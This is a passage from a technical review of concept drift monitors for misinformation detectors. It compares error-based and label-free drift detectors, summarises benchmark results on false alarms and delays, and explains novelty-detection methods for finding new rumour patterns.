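| FTDD | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| EWMA | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| EDDM | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| ADWIN | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| RDDM | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Adaptive Random Forest (ensemble) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

Among the single monitors, FTDD, which uses Fisher's exact test to compare recent errors with older ones, did best on abrupt drift but fell behind on the real streams. EDDM and EWMA, a moving average that gives recent errors more weight, were the most consistent. But the differences were small, and on two of the three gradual streams the tree scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, whichever single monitor it used. On artificial data, the ensembles did far better. Another ensemble, AUE, did best on the real streams, scoring 0.88.

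An ensemble replaces the model as well as the monitor, and many trees usually predict better than one, so the results do not show that ensembles detect drift better. Retraining may also have hurt the single monitors' results, since Khan and Sadaoui set the window to 50 items throughout. Most importantly for an operator, AUC does not measure how often a monitor raises alarms, so one that triggers retraining every few hundred items for no reason could still score well. The evaluation gives no figures for false alarms or delays.

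### The price in false alarms

Other benchmarks from 2026 do count them. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) shows how much the results depend on the model whose errors the monitor follows. They ran ADWIN, CUSUM and DDM on one artificial stream with gradual drift, each time with a different learning model.

| Model | Monitor | Items between false alarms | Average delay | Drifts missed |
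|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 4,365 | 405 | 30% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 28,891 | 841 | 30% |
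| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | DDM | 23,130 | 358 | 80% |

ADWIN misses fewer drifts than CUSUM with two of the models but raises many more false alarms with all three. Of the three monitors, DDM raises the fewest false alarms with Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic model, and the most with the Hoeffding tree. An operator using DDM who switched from Naive Bayes to the Hoeffding tree would get about 170 times as many false alarms.

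Iovine and colleagues then ran ten monitors at default settings on 16 streams, using a deliberately simple reference model to separate the monitors' performance from the models'. ADWIN ranked highest for the share of drifts it detected and was among the fastest, but it was also among the most prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. Most monitors did worse on gradual drift, where the error rate never jumps.

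*What Changed?* (2026) tested how well these monitors detect drift when no false alarms are allowed. It tried to tune each one to raise none on streams without drift, then tested it on streams with drift. DDM and EDDM could not be tuned this way because they raised false alarms on stable data at every sensitivity. At settings that produced no false alarms, Page-Hinkley missed every drift in SEA, a standard artificial stream, and ADWIN missed 60% of them. Few operators would insist on such a harsh requirement, but DDM's failure to meet it contrasts with its cautious record in Iovine and colleagues' main test. The choice of model may explain the difference, as may the trap of a lucky start.

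Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 monitors on seven real datasets with artificially inserted drifts, and again found a different order. The most consistent were SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent errors with earlier ones, much as ADWIN does. When the correct labels of some items changed abruptly, the case closest to the baby-formula recall, SEED had an average rank of 1.1, compared with 7.1 for ADWIN and 9.9 for DDM. ABCD had the fewest false alarms among the accurate monitors. SEED raised a moderate number in this test but was among the most prone to them in Iovine and colleagues' benchmark. Page-Hinkley was among the worst almost everywhere, even after tuning.

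Rankings from one benchmark are therefore a poor basis for choosing a monitor for another stream. Across benchmarks, though, monitors tend to have difficulty with gradual drift, and faster ones tend to raise more false alarms. An earlier comparison, *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022), concluded that the monitors of its day were not fully reliable as alarms, and that those that track errors were weak on slow drifts. An operator can at least run a candidate monitor with the actual detector on a past period with no known change and count the alarms. This test doesn't show whether acting on the alarms improves accuracy.

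### Changes that leave the error rate alone, and errors without real drift

A distribution can shift while the error rate stays the same. A detector may miss more health rumours but wrongly flag fewer honest posts about politics, and the two changes cancel out. Or its confidence may fall without yet causing more errors. Suppose a detector gave false claims about a vaccine a 95% probability of being rumours in March, and gives similar claims 60% in June. It classifies them correctly both times, so an error monitor detects no change, although a slightly larger fall in confidence would cause errors.

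Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, use this loss of certainty as an early signal. Their prediction-uncertainty index for an item is

u = 1 − (the probability that the detector gave to the correct label).

In the vaccine example u rises from 0.05 to 0.40. The index needs labels just as the error rate does, because without the correct label nobody knows which probability to subtract. It can give notice earlier in the course of a drift, but it cannot shorten the wait for a fact-checker. (Monitors that follow only the detector's confidence in its own answer do without labels, but they measure something else.)

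Their monitor, PUDD, puts all misjudged items in one bin of a histogram and sorts the correctly judged ones into several bins according to u. It divides the recent stream into an older and a newer part at different points. For each split, it compares the two parts' histograms with a chi-square test, which checks whether the counts differ by more than chance would explain. If the smallest p-value falls below a set threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

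Lu and colleagues prove that two periods with identical histograms must have identical error rates, but that equal error rates do not imply identical histograms. The index therefore contains all the information in the error rate and more. PUDD may still react later than a test of errors alone, because with a limited number of items, a test spread over many bins can need more data to confirm a plain rise in errors. PUDD also tries many dividing points without correcting for their number, so its threshold limits false alarms for each comparison but not for the whole stream.

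Their experiments compared PUDD with seven older monitors, including DDM and ADWIN. Models that kept learning from the stream were most accurate with PUDD in 17 of 24 combinations of dataset and model, though many of the margins were under one percentage point. When models retrained only after an alarm, PUDD came first in 15 of the 24, but on the electricity data one model reached between 59% and 63% accuracy with PUDD and 70% with Page-Hinkley. The experiments measured accuracy after adaptation, so they don't show how many of PUDD's additional alarms were false.

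Conversely, the error rate can rise although no correct label has changed. *What Changed?* found that the tuned error monitors still raised alarms on a stream with purely virtual drift, and counted this as a fault because an alarm implies that the detector needs retraining. That seems too strict for misinformation, because a detector with few examples of a newly common subject may well need more training. A fairer criticism is that the alarm does not show whether the correct labels have changed or only the inputs.

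### Rare rumours in a large average

Most posts are not rumours, so the overall error rate mainly reflects how the detector handles non-rumours. Suppose 2% of posts are rumours, and the detector wrongly flags 3% of non-rumours and misses 10% of rumours. Its overall error rate is 3.1%. If a new kind of rumour appears and the detector starts missing 60% of all rumours, its overall error rate rises only to 4.1%. If this happened after 10,000 stable posts, DDM would need about 6,100 more posts to signal drift. About 120 of those would be rumours, and the detector would miss more than 70 of them.

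Tracking each class separately helps a great deal. If DDM tracks only the rumours, it raises the alarm after about 18 rumours, or roughly 900 posts overall. But each additional monitor adds its own false alarms, and statistics for a rare class are initially based on few examples.

A separate monitor for missed rumours also depends on somebody finding those rumours. If moderators check only the posts that the detector flags, they find honest posts it flagged by mistake but not rumours it missed. The measured error rate can then improve during a drift, because the detector flags fewer and fewer of the new rumours. To detect such a drift, the operator needs labels for a random sample of unflagged posts, most of which will be harmless.

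### Alarms cannot come before labels

Even a perfect error monitor detects drift after a delay. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) points out that most monitors need a minimum number of new items to detect a change. When labels are scarce and late, collecting enough labeled items can take days.

Suppose a platform judges 1,000 posts a day and receives labels for 5% of them, each after two days. The 70 labelled items DDM needed in the first example would then take 1,400 posts to collect. With the two-day wait for labels, the alarm would come about three and a half days after the drift, when the detector had already judged 3,400 posts. With the longer history, the alarm would take more than eight days, and a rumour about a breaking event may have stopped spreading by then.

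The benchmarks don't include this wait. Cerqueira and colleagues assume that each label arrives right after the prediction, which they list as a limitation of their work, and Iovine and colleagues' reference model receives its labels the same way. The delays measured in these benchmarks are therefore best cases. Cerqueira and colleagues consider it impractical to monitor a detector's performance at all when verification takes a long time.

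## Detecting drift before labels arrive

Some monitors track signals that are available without waiting for labels. These can be the posts themselves, the detector's scores, or explanations of those scores, which indicate the features or connections the detector relied on. None of these signals measures accuracy, so an alarm means only that something has changed, not that the detector has become less accurate.

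### Comparing an old window with a recent one

Most label-free monitors share a basic design, described in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024). A reference window holds items from a period that should be stable, and a second window holds the most recent items. A two-sample test then checks whether both sets could plausibly come from the same distribution.

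Take the age of the posting account, with 500 posts in each window. For every possible age, the monitor computes the share of posts in each window that come from younger accounts. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose this gap is at one month, because 30% of the old posts and 45% of the recent ones come from accounts younger than that. The gap is then 0.15. If nothing had changed, it would exceed

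1.36 × sqrt(1/n_0 + 1/n_1)

only about 5% of the time, where n_0 and n_1 are the numbers of items in the two windows. Here the limit is 0.086, so the monitor raises an alarm. With 50 posts in each window the limit would be 0.27, and the same gap would cause no alarm.

The reference window can be fixed, with items from the start of the concept, or it can slide just behind the recent window. With a sliding reference, a false claim whose wording changes slightly every week may never cause an alarm, because the two windows are always close together in time. A fixed reference reveals the accumulated change, but it keeps causing alarms after a drift until the operator replaces it. Neither kind works well if it spans a drift. Lukats and colleagues found that none of the papers they reviewed explained how to choose a window size that captures a stable concept, and *The Window Dilemma* (2026) calls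 drift detection itself ill-posed.

Testing each feature separately creates two further problems. With 20 independent features and a 5% limit for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them causes a false alarm. Separate tests also miss changes in how features combine. New accounts and links to old articles may each be as common as before, but if they now occur in the same posts, no single feature has changed. (The test does not have to use raw features. Nguyen and colleagues' rumour system tests distances to anchor examples.)

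### D3: telling old items from new ones

D3, the Discriminative Drift Detector, uses all the features together. It turns the comparison into a classification task:

1. Give every item in the old window the artificial label 0 and every recent item the label 1. These labels record only when an item arrived, so they require no fact-checking.
2. Train a simple classifier, usually a linear one, on part of the items to predict which window an item came from.
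3. Test it on the remaining items and compute the AUC.
4. Raise an alarm if the AUC exceeds a threshold, then refill the windows.

Suppose the test set contains ten old posts and ten recent ones, which makes 100 pairs of one old and one recent post. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier gives the recent post the higher score in 50 of the 100 pairs, so it has found no difference between the windows. An AUC of 0.8 means it ranks 80 pairs correctly. With an alarm threshold of 0.7, only the AUC of 0.8 triggers an alarm.

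Lukats and colleagues tried AUC thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. A low threshold can cause false alarms when windows are small. If nothing has changed and each window supplies 50 test items, the AUC will exceed 0.6 about 4% of the time by chance. With 500 items from each window, this would almost never happen.

A high threshold has a different drawback, in that D3 detects drift only when a large part of the stream changes. Suppose a share p of the recent posts belongs to a new kind of rumour that the classifier recognises perfectly, while the rest resemble the old posts. The AUC can then be at most (1 + p)/2. If the new rumour makes up 10% of recent posts, the maximum is 0.55. It would have to make up 40% for the AUC to reach a threshold of 0.7.

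Asadi (2026), in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, measured how well several kinds of monitor cope with such dilution. The comparison covered eight existing methods, including a classifier test like D3's and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of items within each window with the similarity between windows. The task was to tell windows that contained some anomalous items from clean ones, on seven datasets such as network traffic and medical images. When 2% of the items were anomalous, none of the eight had an average AUC above 0.73. (This AUC measures how well a monitor ranks whole windows, not single items as in D3.)

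Asadi's own method scored 0.86. It represents the reference data as a set of clusters and computes the share of recent items that fall outside all of them. Because the method counts unusual items directly, ordinary items do not dilute this share as they dilute D3's score. But if familiar health rumours triple in number, they all stay within known clusters, so the method misses a change that MMD can detect.

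### Tracking scores and imitating the detector

A test on the inputs reacts to a change in any feature, including those the detector ignores. The same two-window test can instead compare the detector's scores, or just the share of posts it flags. This takes little compute, but the result is ambiguous. If the share of flagged posts rises from 8% to 14%, rumours may have become more common, or the detector may have started flagging honest posts.

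*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) proposes monitoring a detector with a second model, called the student. The trained detector, or teacher, labels its own training items, and the student trains on those predictions instead of the correct labels. The student therefore learns to imitate the detector, including its mistakes. Once the stream starts, both models classify every post. An ordinary error monitor such as Page-Hinkley or ADWIN receives a 1 when they disagree and a 0 when they agree, and checks for a rise in the disagreement rate.

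For example, the two models might disagree on 3% of posts in a stable period and on 12% after a new kind of rumour appears. The student has learned to match the detector on familiar posts, but the two may generalise differently to unfamiliar ones. If both classify the new posts the same way, the method raises no alarm, even if both are wrong. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues tested the method on 19 streams and found it competitive with other monitors and more conservative about raising alarms.

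### Changes that label-free monitors miss

The baby-formula recall shows the basic limit in numbers:

- March: 100 of 1,000 posts announce the recall, and their correct label is "rumour".
- June: 100 of 1,000 posts announce the recall, and their correct label is "not rumour".

If the posts are otherwise the same, P(X) is identical in both months and only P(Y|X) differs. A two-sample test then compares two identical distributions, and D3's AUC stays at 0.5. Monitoring the detector's scores, its disagreements with a student model or its explanations doesn't help either, because an unchanged detector produces the same results on identical posts. Label-free monitors can detect real drift only if the inputs change along with it. In practice the inputs often do change, since an actual recall would also bring official notices and news reports.

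Cerqueira and colleagues' 2026 benchmark included two label-free monitors, STUDD and ABCD(X), a version of ABCD that tracks features instead of errors. The table gives their average ranks among 14 monitors for abrupt drifts, where 1 is best. For comparison, it also includes SEED, which tracks errors and received every label immediately.

| Change in the stream | ABCD(X) | STUDD | SEED |
|---|---|---|---|
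| Features change places | 1.0 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Items with high values of one feature disappear | 12.7 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| One class becomes rarer | 13.1 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| Correct label of one class changes | 13.1 | 9.6 | 1.1 |

In the last row, only P(Y|X) changes. But the basic limit does not explain ABCD(X)'s poor results in the two middle rows. Removing half the values of a feature changes P(X) directly, and making one class rarer usually changes it too, because items from different classes tend to look different. An input monitor can therefore miss a change even when it affects the inputs.

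Conversely, many input changes do no harm. During a World Cup, posts about football may fill the stream while the detector judges them as accurately as other posts. Large windows make alarms about harmless changes more likely. With 100,000 posts in each window, the threshold for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test falls to 0.006, so a shift of less than one percentage point in the distribution of account ages can trigger an alarm. The test has detected a real change, but retraining the detector would be a waste of effort.

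### Explanations as an early warning

Explanations of a detector's decisions might help to single out the changes that affect it. Suppose a detector can recognise a coordinated campaign either by a dense cluster of new accounts or by many links to one old article, and relies mostly on the accounts. If the campaign gradually moves to older accounts, the detector still catches it by the links. Its accuracy stays the same, but the explanations now show that it relies on the links. A monitor that tracks explanations could raise an alarm before the links change too and the detector fails.

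Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, tested this idea with a fixed graph classifier and an explainer, a second model that estimates how important each edge was to the classifier's decision. Their main monitor takes the edges that mattered in a reference period and measures how much importance they have lost since. The nodes of one graph need not correspond to those of the next, and renumbering the nodes of unchanged graphs shifted a simpler version of the measure by 0.69. Szandala and Raczkowski therefore grouped edges by how well connected their endpoints are, which reduced this shift to zero.

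Lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the point where a statistical guarantee failed. The guarantee was that the classifier's set of possible labels for each graph should contain the correct one at least 90% of the time. Each artificial stream had 130 steps, with 64 small graphs per step. Either of two patterns, A and B, was enough to recognise a positive graph. The table shows the median lead in steps over 30 runs for each type of change. A negative lead means the alarm came after the guarantee had failed.

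| Change | Main monitor | With a second monitor added |
|---|---|---|
| A's edges thin out, then B's | 9 | 14.5 |
| A's nodes disappear, then B weakens | 13 | 13 |
| The same, with unrelated new traffic | 8 | 8 |
| A's edges reroute through new nodes, then B weakens | −14 | 8.5 |
| A and B collapse together | −1 | 0 |
| Background connections become denser, which does harm | no alarm in 30 runs | alarm in 29 of 30 runs |

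The second monitor tracks how importance is distributed among types of edge. Szandala and Raczkowski added it after the main monitor had failed on rerouted edges, so the improvement on those edges is weaker evidence than the results they had predicted. On a harmless change, the main monitor raised no alarms in 30 runs, and the two monitors together raised one alarm in ten held-out runs.

An early warning also requires a detector that has a second pattern to fall back on. Of the 30 trained models, 18 remained accurate enough without pattern A. When A's nodes disappeared, these 18 had a median lead of 29 steps, while the other 12 usually gave no warning. An operator can check for a fallback pattern before deployment, but only with labelled data and a good guess about which pattern will weaken first.

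Simpler monitors warned at least as early. When Szandala and Raczkowski tuned each monitor to raise no alarm on harmless changes, one that compared only the number of connections per node had a median lead of 8 steps, versus 3 for the main explanation monitor. But at its default setting, the simpler monitor raised alarms in 87% of runs with harmless changes. The main advantage of explanations here was fewer unnecessary alarms.

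Szandala and Raczkowski ran a test on real graphs using Elliptic, a network of Bitcoin transactions, some of which are labeled "illicit". They first removed well-connected nodes, which was harmless, and later gave illicit transactions the features of legal ones, which was harmful. The main monitor raised an alarm in all 15 runs, a median of 27 steps before accuracy fell, and raised no false alarms in 15 runs without drift. But the lead depends largely on their schedule, which put the harmless stage first. Elliptic also contains one real abrupt drift, caused by the shutdown of a darknet market, and none of the label-free monitors in that test gave a warning or raised an alarm when it happened. It is still unknown whether explanations can give early warning of gradual, harmful drift that nobody has staged.

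### Bursts in streaming graphs

*Transient Concepts in Streaming Graphs* (Sheshbolouki and Özsu, 2025) presents two methods that monitor the stream of edges itself, so they need neither labels nor a detector. The first, SGDD, tracks "butterflies", in which two users both connect to the same two products. In a rumour graph, a butterfly could be two accounts that share the same two links. The second, SGDP, is fast and protects privacy because it ignores what the edges connect and uses only the sizes of bursts, which are groups of edges that arrive with the same timestamp. It signals a drift when enough recent values of the average burst size lie above or below the current one.

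Sheshbolouki and Özsu tested SGDD and SGDP on 20 streams of about a million edges each. The first 1,000 edges in each stream came from real Amazon data, and a model generated the rest. They counted the switch to generated data as the first drift and two or three changes to the model's settings as later ones. SGDD's signals came so late that the researchers could not tell delayed detections from false alarms. They report that SGDP predicted drifts 0.19 milliseconds to 7.4 seconds of processing time in advance.

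These figures are poor evidence of prediction, because any signal between two drifts counted as a warning of the second one. SGDP's first signal came 990 edges before the switch to generated data, after only about ten Amazon records, which could not have revealed when a researcher would change the data source. The earliest warnings of the next drift came about 198,000 or 398,000 edges before it, but only one or two thousand edges after the previous drift, so they may well be late detections of the previous one.

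SGDP also made clear errors. In seven of the ten streams with gradual drift, it gave no signal between the last two drifts. In seven of the ten with recurring drift, it gave signals after the last drift, when no more changes were coming. The study did not measure any detector's accuracy, so it cannot show whether the changes would have done harm. Burst sizes could still be a useful signal for coordinated posting, but a test would have to link each signal to the drift that caused it.

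### Seven label-free monitors on real streams

Lukats and colleagues found 61 publications on label-free drift detection, but only ten described a monitor that met their criteria, which included needing no labels at all and being described fully enough to implement. They tested seven of these monitors on 11 real streams, which included weather records, electricity prices and measurements of insects' wingbeats, but no misinformation.

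Only one stream had suitable drifts at known times. It consists of 52,848 wingbeat measurements with five abrupt drifts, which its creators produced through changes in temperature. Lukats and colleagues scored each monitor with the mean time ratio:

MTR = (items between false alarms / average delay) × (1 − share of drifts missed).

The table shows each monitor's results at the settings with the highest score.

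| Monitor | Items between false alarms | Average delay | Drifts missed | MTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 20,664 | 92 | 60% | 104.6 |
| BNDM | 4,927 | 146 | 0% | 33.7 |
| SPLL | 5,185 | 133 | 20% | 31.2 |
| CSDDM | 2,328 | 220 | 0% | 10.6 |
| OCDD | 3,348 | 340 | 20% | 7.9 |
| IBDD | 2,451 | 211 | 40% | 7.0 |
| UDetect | 1,446 | 248 | 20% | 4.7 |

D3 has by far the highest score, although it missed three of the five drifts. Its long intervals between false alarms and short delays outweigh the misses in the formula. BNDM, which tests each feature separately, detected all five and would be a better choice for an operator who must catch every drift. These results are best cases, since choosing the settings required knowing when the drifts occurred.

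For the other streams, Lukats and colleagues had to judge the monitors indirectly, by the accuracy of a Hoeffding tree that started afresh after every alarm. On most streams, more alarms meant higher accuracy up to a point, whether or not the alarms matched real drifts. They also computed the gain in accuracy per alarm, but this measure favoured monitors that raised few alarms. The two measures conflicted on seven of the 11 streams. IBDD most often gave the highest accuracy, while D3 and SPLL did best on gain per alarm. The tree received every correct label immediately after its prediction, so the study shows how the monitors work without labels, but not how a whole system would adapt without them.

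### How the 2026 benchmarks change the scoring

The two benchmark frameworks from 2026 try to correct problems in how drift monitors are evaluated. Cerqueira and colleagues object to judging a monitor by accuracy after retraining, because that accuracy also depends on how well the model adapts. Artificial streams have known drifts but may be too simple. Many researchers also tune a monitor on the same data they use to test it. Some earlier scores ignored delay, so an alarm could come far too late and still receive full credit.

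They shuffle a real dataset to remove any drift it already contains, then insert a drift at a random point. They repeat this 50 times for each dataset and type of drift, and tune each monitor only on the other six datasets. Tuning improved most monitors and accounted for much of STEPD's high rank, but it did not help SEED. The rankings also depended on the type of drift. GMA, another monitor that tracks errors, had an average rank of 9.0 when items with high values disappeared abruptly, but 3.9, the best of any monitor, when they disappeared gradually. Shuffling has a drawback for studying rumours, because it breaks up their bursts.

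Iovine and colleagues criticise the mean time ratio because it has no upper limit and is undefined for a monitor with fewer than two false alarms, even though that monitor may be the best one. When they compared ADWIN, CUSUM and DDM on a stream with gradual drift, DDM had the highest ratio with Naive Bayes, despite missing most of the drifts, and the lowest with a Hoeffding tree. They also found no agreed rule for repeated alarms after a single drift. Some studies ignore every alarm after the first, while others count the later ones as false.

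In their framework, the first alarm within a set period after a drift counts as a detection, and further alarms in that period count neither for nor against the monitor. The new score runs from 0 to 1:

M_1 = (share of drifts detected) × (1 − share of alarms that are false) × (1 − average delay / maximum delay).

A monitor that detects two of five drifts can score at most 0.4, even with no false alarms, and it scores 0.36 if it also uses a tenth of the permitted delay. A monitor that detects all five drifts but raises five false alarms and uses a fifth of the permitted delay scores 0.40. ADWIN did well under the new score in the main test, and it had the lowest mean time ratio on the gradual stream with two of the three models.

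The new score still depends on the test stream. If a monitor raises a false alarm every 10,000 items, a larger share of its alarms will be false on a stream with long stable periods, even though the monitor is the same. Iovine and colleagues applied the score only to monitors that track errors, so there are no comparable results for D3, STUDD or any other label-free method.

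## Recognising a pattern that matches no past example

A drift monitor that compares windows can detect that a stream has changed, but somebody still has to find the posts that caused the change. The detector rarely helps, because an ordinary classifier has no output for a post that is unlike anything in its training data. If it has two labels, their probabilities add up to 100%, so every post gets one or the other.

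The label often comes with high confidence. Logistic regression draws a boundary between the two classes and computes

P(rumour) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z grows in proportion to the post's distance from the boundary. If familiar rumours have values of z between 1 and 3, they get probabilities between 73% and 95%. A new kind of post may lie far out on the same side, where there are no training examples, and have a z of 10. Its probability is then 99.995%, although the detector has no evidence about such posts. Training penalises mistakes only on the training examples, so the shape of the formula determines the answer everywhere else. Neural networks usually end in a similar formula and can fail in the same way.

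Low confidence is not a reliable sign of novelty either, because a familiar post that lies between the classes also gets a score of about 50%. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Weak Supervision on Streaming Unlabeled Data*, Suprem (2020) used social media posts about disasters to test monitors that track items near the decision boundary. The monitors failed because the models had so many features that they were always confident.

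### Three clusters and a distant post

A detector that labels each post by its nearest stored examples has the same problem, because some example is always the nearest. For example, a detector might score stories from 0 to 10 on how much they spread through new accounts and how fast they spread. Its stored examples form three clusters, with each example within a distance of 1 from its cluster's centre. A new story scores (9, 6).

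| Cluster | Label | Centre | Distance to the new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | rumour | (2, 2) | 8.1 |
| B | rumour | (8, 2) | 4.1 |
| C | not rumour | (2, 8) | 7.3 |

The story gets B's label, "rumour". A vote among the five nearest examples would not reveal the problem, because all of B's examples are at most 5.1 away and all of C's are at least 6.3 away, so the vote would be unanimous.

A distance threshold lets the detector return "no match". If the detector accepts only stories within 1.5 of a centre, it rejects the new one. It still classifies a story at (8, 3.2) as a rumour of kind B, because that story is 1.2 from B's centre.

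### Setting the threshold

Real clusters differ in width, so one fixed distance limit rarely suits them all. A common solution is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an item lies from a centre in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between features. With a single feature, the usual limit is three standard deviations.

Asadi shows why this limit fails when there are many features. Each feature adds a little to the distance, so an ordinary item with d features lies about sqrt(d) standard deviations from the centre of its own cluster. If the cluster is bell-shaped, about 1% of its items lie more than 3 standard deviations from the centre with two features, 44% with nine, and practically all with 36. Asadi raises the limit with the number of features to keep 99% of a cluster's items inside, which gives a limit of 4.1 for six features and 9.7 for 64. The vectors that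 language models compute from posts often have several hundred features, far more than any dataset in Asadi's tests.

A threshold that wrongly rejects few ordinary items may also miss most of the unusual ones. Asadi measured this with a related score, the probability density that the clusters assign to an item. The table shows results for thresholds meant to wrongly reject 1% and 0.1% of ordinary items.

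| Dataset | Features | Ordinary items rejected, target 1% | Anomalies caught, target 1% | Anomalies caught, target 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-http (web connections) | 3 | 1.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mammography | 6 | 1.1% | 34% | 20% |
| Shuttle (spacecraft data) | 9 | 1.1% | 99% | 96% |
| Pendigits (handwriting) | 16 | 1.1% | 19% | 1% |
| Satellite | 36 | 1.8% | 61% | 51% |
| Optdigits (handwriting) | 64 | 4.1% | 15% | 1% |

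The number of anomalies the threshold caught depended mostly on their distance from the ordinary items. An operator cannot know that distance for a pattern that has not appeared yet. With many features, the threshold also rejected more ordinary items than intended.

### From rejected items to a new class

A single rejected post may just be odd. Methods for concept evolution therefore wait until several rejected items resemble each other. Two well-known ones are ECSMiner, which Mohammad Masud and colleagues published in 2011, and MINAS, which Elaine Faria and colleagues published in 2016. They differ in detail but follow the same basic procedure:

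1. Cluster the labelled training items, and keep the centre, radius and label of each cluster.
2. Compare each arriving item with these clusters. If it falls inside one, label it. Otherwise put it in a buffer.
3. When the buffer holds enough items, look for groups among them.
4. Check whether each group is large enough, and whether its members are closer to each other than to any known cluster.
5. Declare a group that passes to be a new class, add it to the model and seek a label for it.

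The fourth step is necessary because common clustering methods divide any set of items into groups, even if they have nothing in common. Both methods use a version of the silhouette,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a measures the distance between the group's own members and b the distance to the nearest known cluster. If twenty more stories arrive close to the one at (9, 6), a might be 0.8 and b 4.1, so s is 0.80. A loose collection of odd posts with an a of 5 and a b of 4 gets −0.2 and fails.

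ECSMiner assumes that labels arrive after some delay, and it trains new models on the labelled items. It must also classify each item by a deadline, which limits how long the item can wait in the buffer. MINAS needs no labels after its initial training. It gives each new group a provisional name until an expert supplies a real one. If a group lies close to a known cluster, MINAS treats it as an extension of that cluster's class.

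Oliveira and colleagues formally define a class as novel until the operator retrains the model with it and adds it to the set of possible labels. A new group of posts in a rumour stream still gets one of the two existing labels, but the procedure cannot determine which.

Other methods update the clusters continuously instead of waiting for a buffer to fill. DenStream keeps provisional clusters, which become full clusters if enough recent items join them and fade otherwise. *Online Density-Based Clustering for Real-Time Narrative Evolution Monitoring* (2026) compared several methods of this kind on past posts from the Ukrainian information space. DenStream did best overall, but there was a trade-off between keeping clusters stable over time and keeping each one to a single narrative.

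### How the settings affect delay and false discoveries

Three settings determine how soon the procedure finds a new pattern. For example, in a stream of 1,000 ordinary posts a day, the threshold might reject 1%, or ten a day. If a new rumour adds 20 posts a day and the threshold rejects 12 of them, the rumour reaches a minimum group size of 30 posts in two and a half days, or a minimum of ten in about 20 hours.

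A looser threshold might reject only one ordinary post a day, but also only four of the 20 daily posts about the rumour. The buffer would contain much less noise, but it would take seven and a half days to collect 30 rumour posts.

A small buffer can prevent discovery altogether by dropping old posts before enough from a new pattern accumulate. For example, a buffer might hold 100 rejected posts and drop the oldest when it is full. If a slower rumour adds four rejected posts a day and ordinary traffic adds ten, the buffer covers about a week and never contains more than about 29 posts from the rumour. A buffer of 200 would solve this but would also keep more old noise.

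Lowering the minimum group size speeds up discovery but makes false discoveries more likely. Ten unusual posts about the same football match can easily form a tight group. Thirty are less likely to, but a minimum of 30 also excludes rumours that never produce that many rejected posts. Checking the buffer frequently also increases the risk of false discoveries, because a group could pass by chance at each check.

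Until the group qualifies, its posts have no label. If the platform has to decide within an hour, it must either treat them as ordinary posts or assign them to the nearest known cluster, which the threshold was meant to prevent.

### Unexplained mass

The second step of the procedure can also monitor drift, because the share of items it rejects is the statistic Asadi used to detect small numbers of anomalies. Asadi calls this share unexplained mass. If 65 of 500 posts match nothing, the unexplained mass is 0.13. When an alarm is triggered, the operator has a list of the posts that caused it, with each post's nearest cluster and its distance from that cluster. D3 and similar tests don't provide this information.

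Asadi compared windows of clean items with windows in which 10% of the items were anomalous. With a fixed limit of three standard deviations, the statistic had an AUC of 0.50 on Satellite and Optdigits, no better than guessing, because nearly every item counted as unexplained. The adjusted limit raised the AUC to 1.00 on Satellite and 0.89 on Optdigits. Among nine methods, the adjusted version was best or tied for best on five of the seven datasets, but it ranked last on Pendigits, with a score of 0.87.

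The method had its main advantage when anomalies were rare. When they made up 5% of the items, its average AUC was 0.94, compared with at most 0.87 for the other eight methods, and the gap was wider at 2%. But a simpler statistic based on the same clusters, the average density score of the items, matched it at 2%. The advantage therefore comes from comparing each item with a model of the reference data rather than from counting the items that fall outside the clusters. Counting was more robust when the data had many features. On Optdigits with 10% anomalies, the average density score had an AUC of only 0.55.

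These windows were drawn at random from fixed datasets, none of them about misinformation, so the test did not include anything like a rumour growing over several days. The statistic also does not measure whether the unexplained items resemble each other. Ten unrelated oddities and ten copies of a new rumour raise it by the same amount, so an operator would still need the grouping step to distinguish them.

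### Where the first labels come from

The most direct way to label a new group is to have a person review some of its posts. Reviewing one group takes far less time than reviewing 30 posts separately, but a small sample leaves room for error. If ten randomly chosen posts from a large group are all false, up to about a quarter of the group could still be true, at the usual 95% confidence level. Choosing only posts near the group's centre makes exceptions easier to miss, because they are probably at the edges.

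A verdict on a claim also doesn't apply to every post about it. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, studied a collection of election rumours in which some posts corrected the rumour instead of spreading it. Corrections use much the same words as the rumour, so clustering by text tends to group them together. If the operator labels the whole group "rumour", the detector learns to flag corrections.

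Weak supervision replaces some human labelling with labels that take less effort to produce but are less reliable. Suprem's system looked for posts about real disasters among posts containing words such as "landslide", about 94% of which were irrelevant. It represented each model's training data by a band around the data's centre, and this band might contain 70% of the items. It used a band instead of a filled circle because, with many features, hardly any items lie near the centre. Posts outside every band went into a general memory. When the drift monitor raised an alarm, the system trained a new model on that memory and updated the existing models with posts from their own bands.

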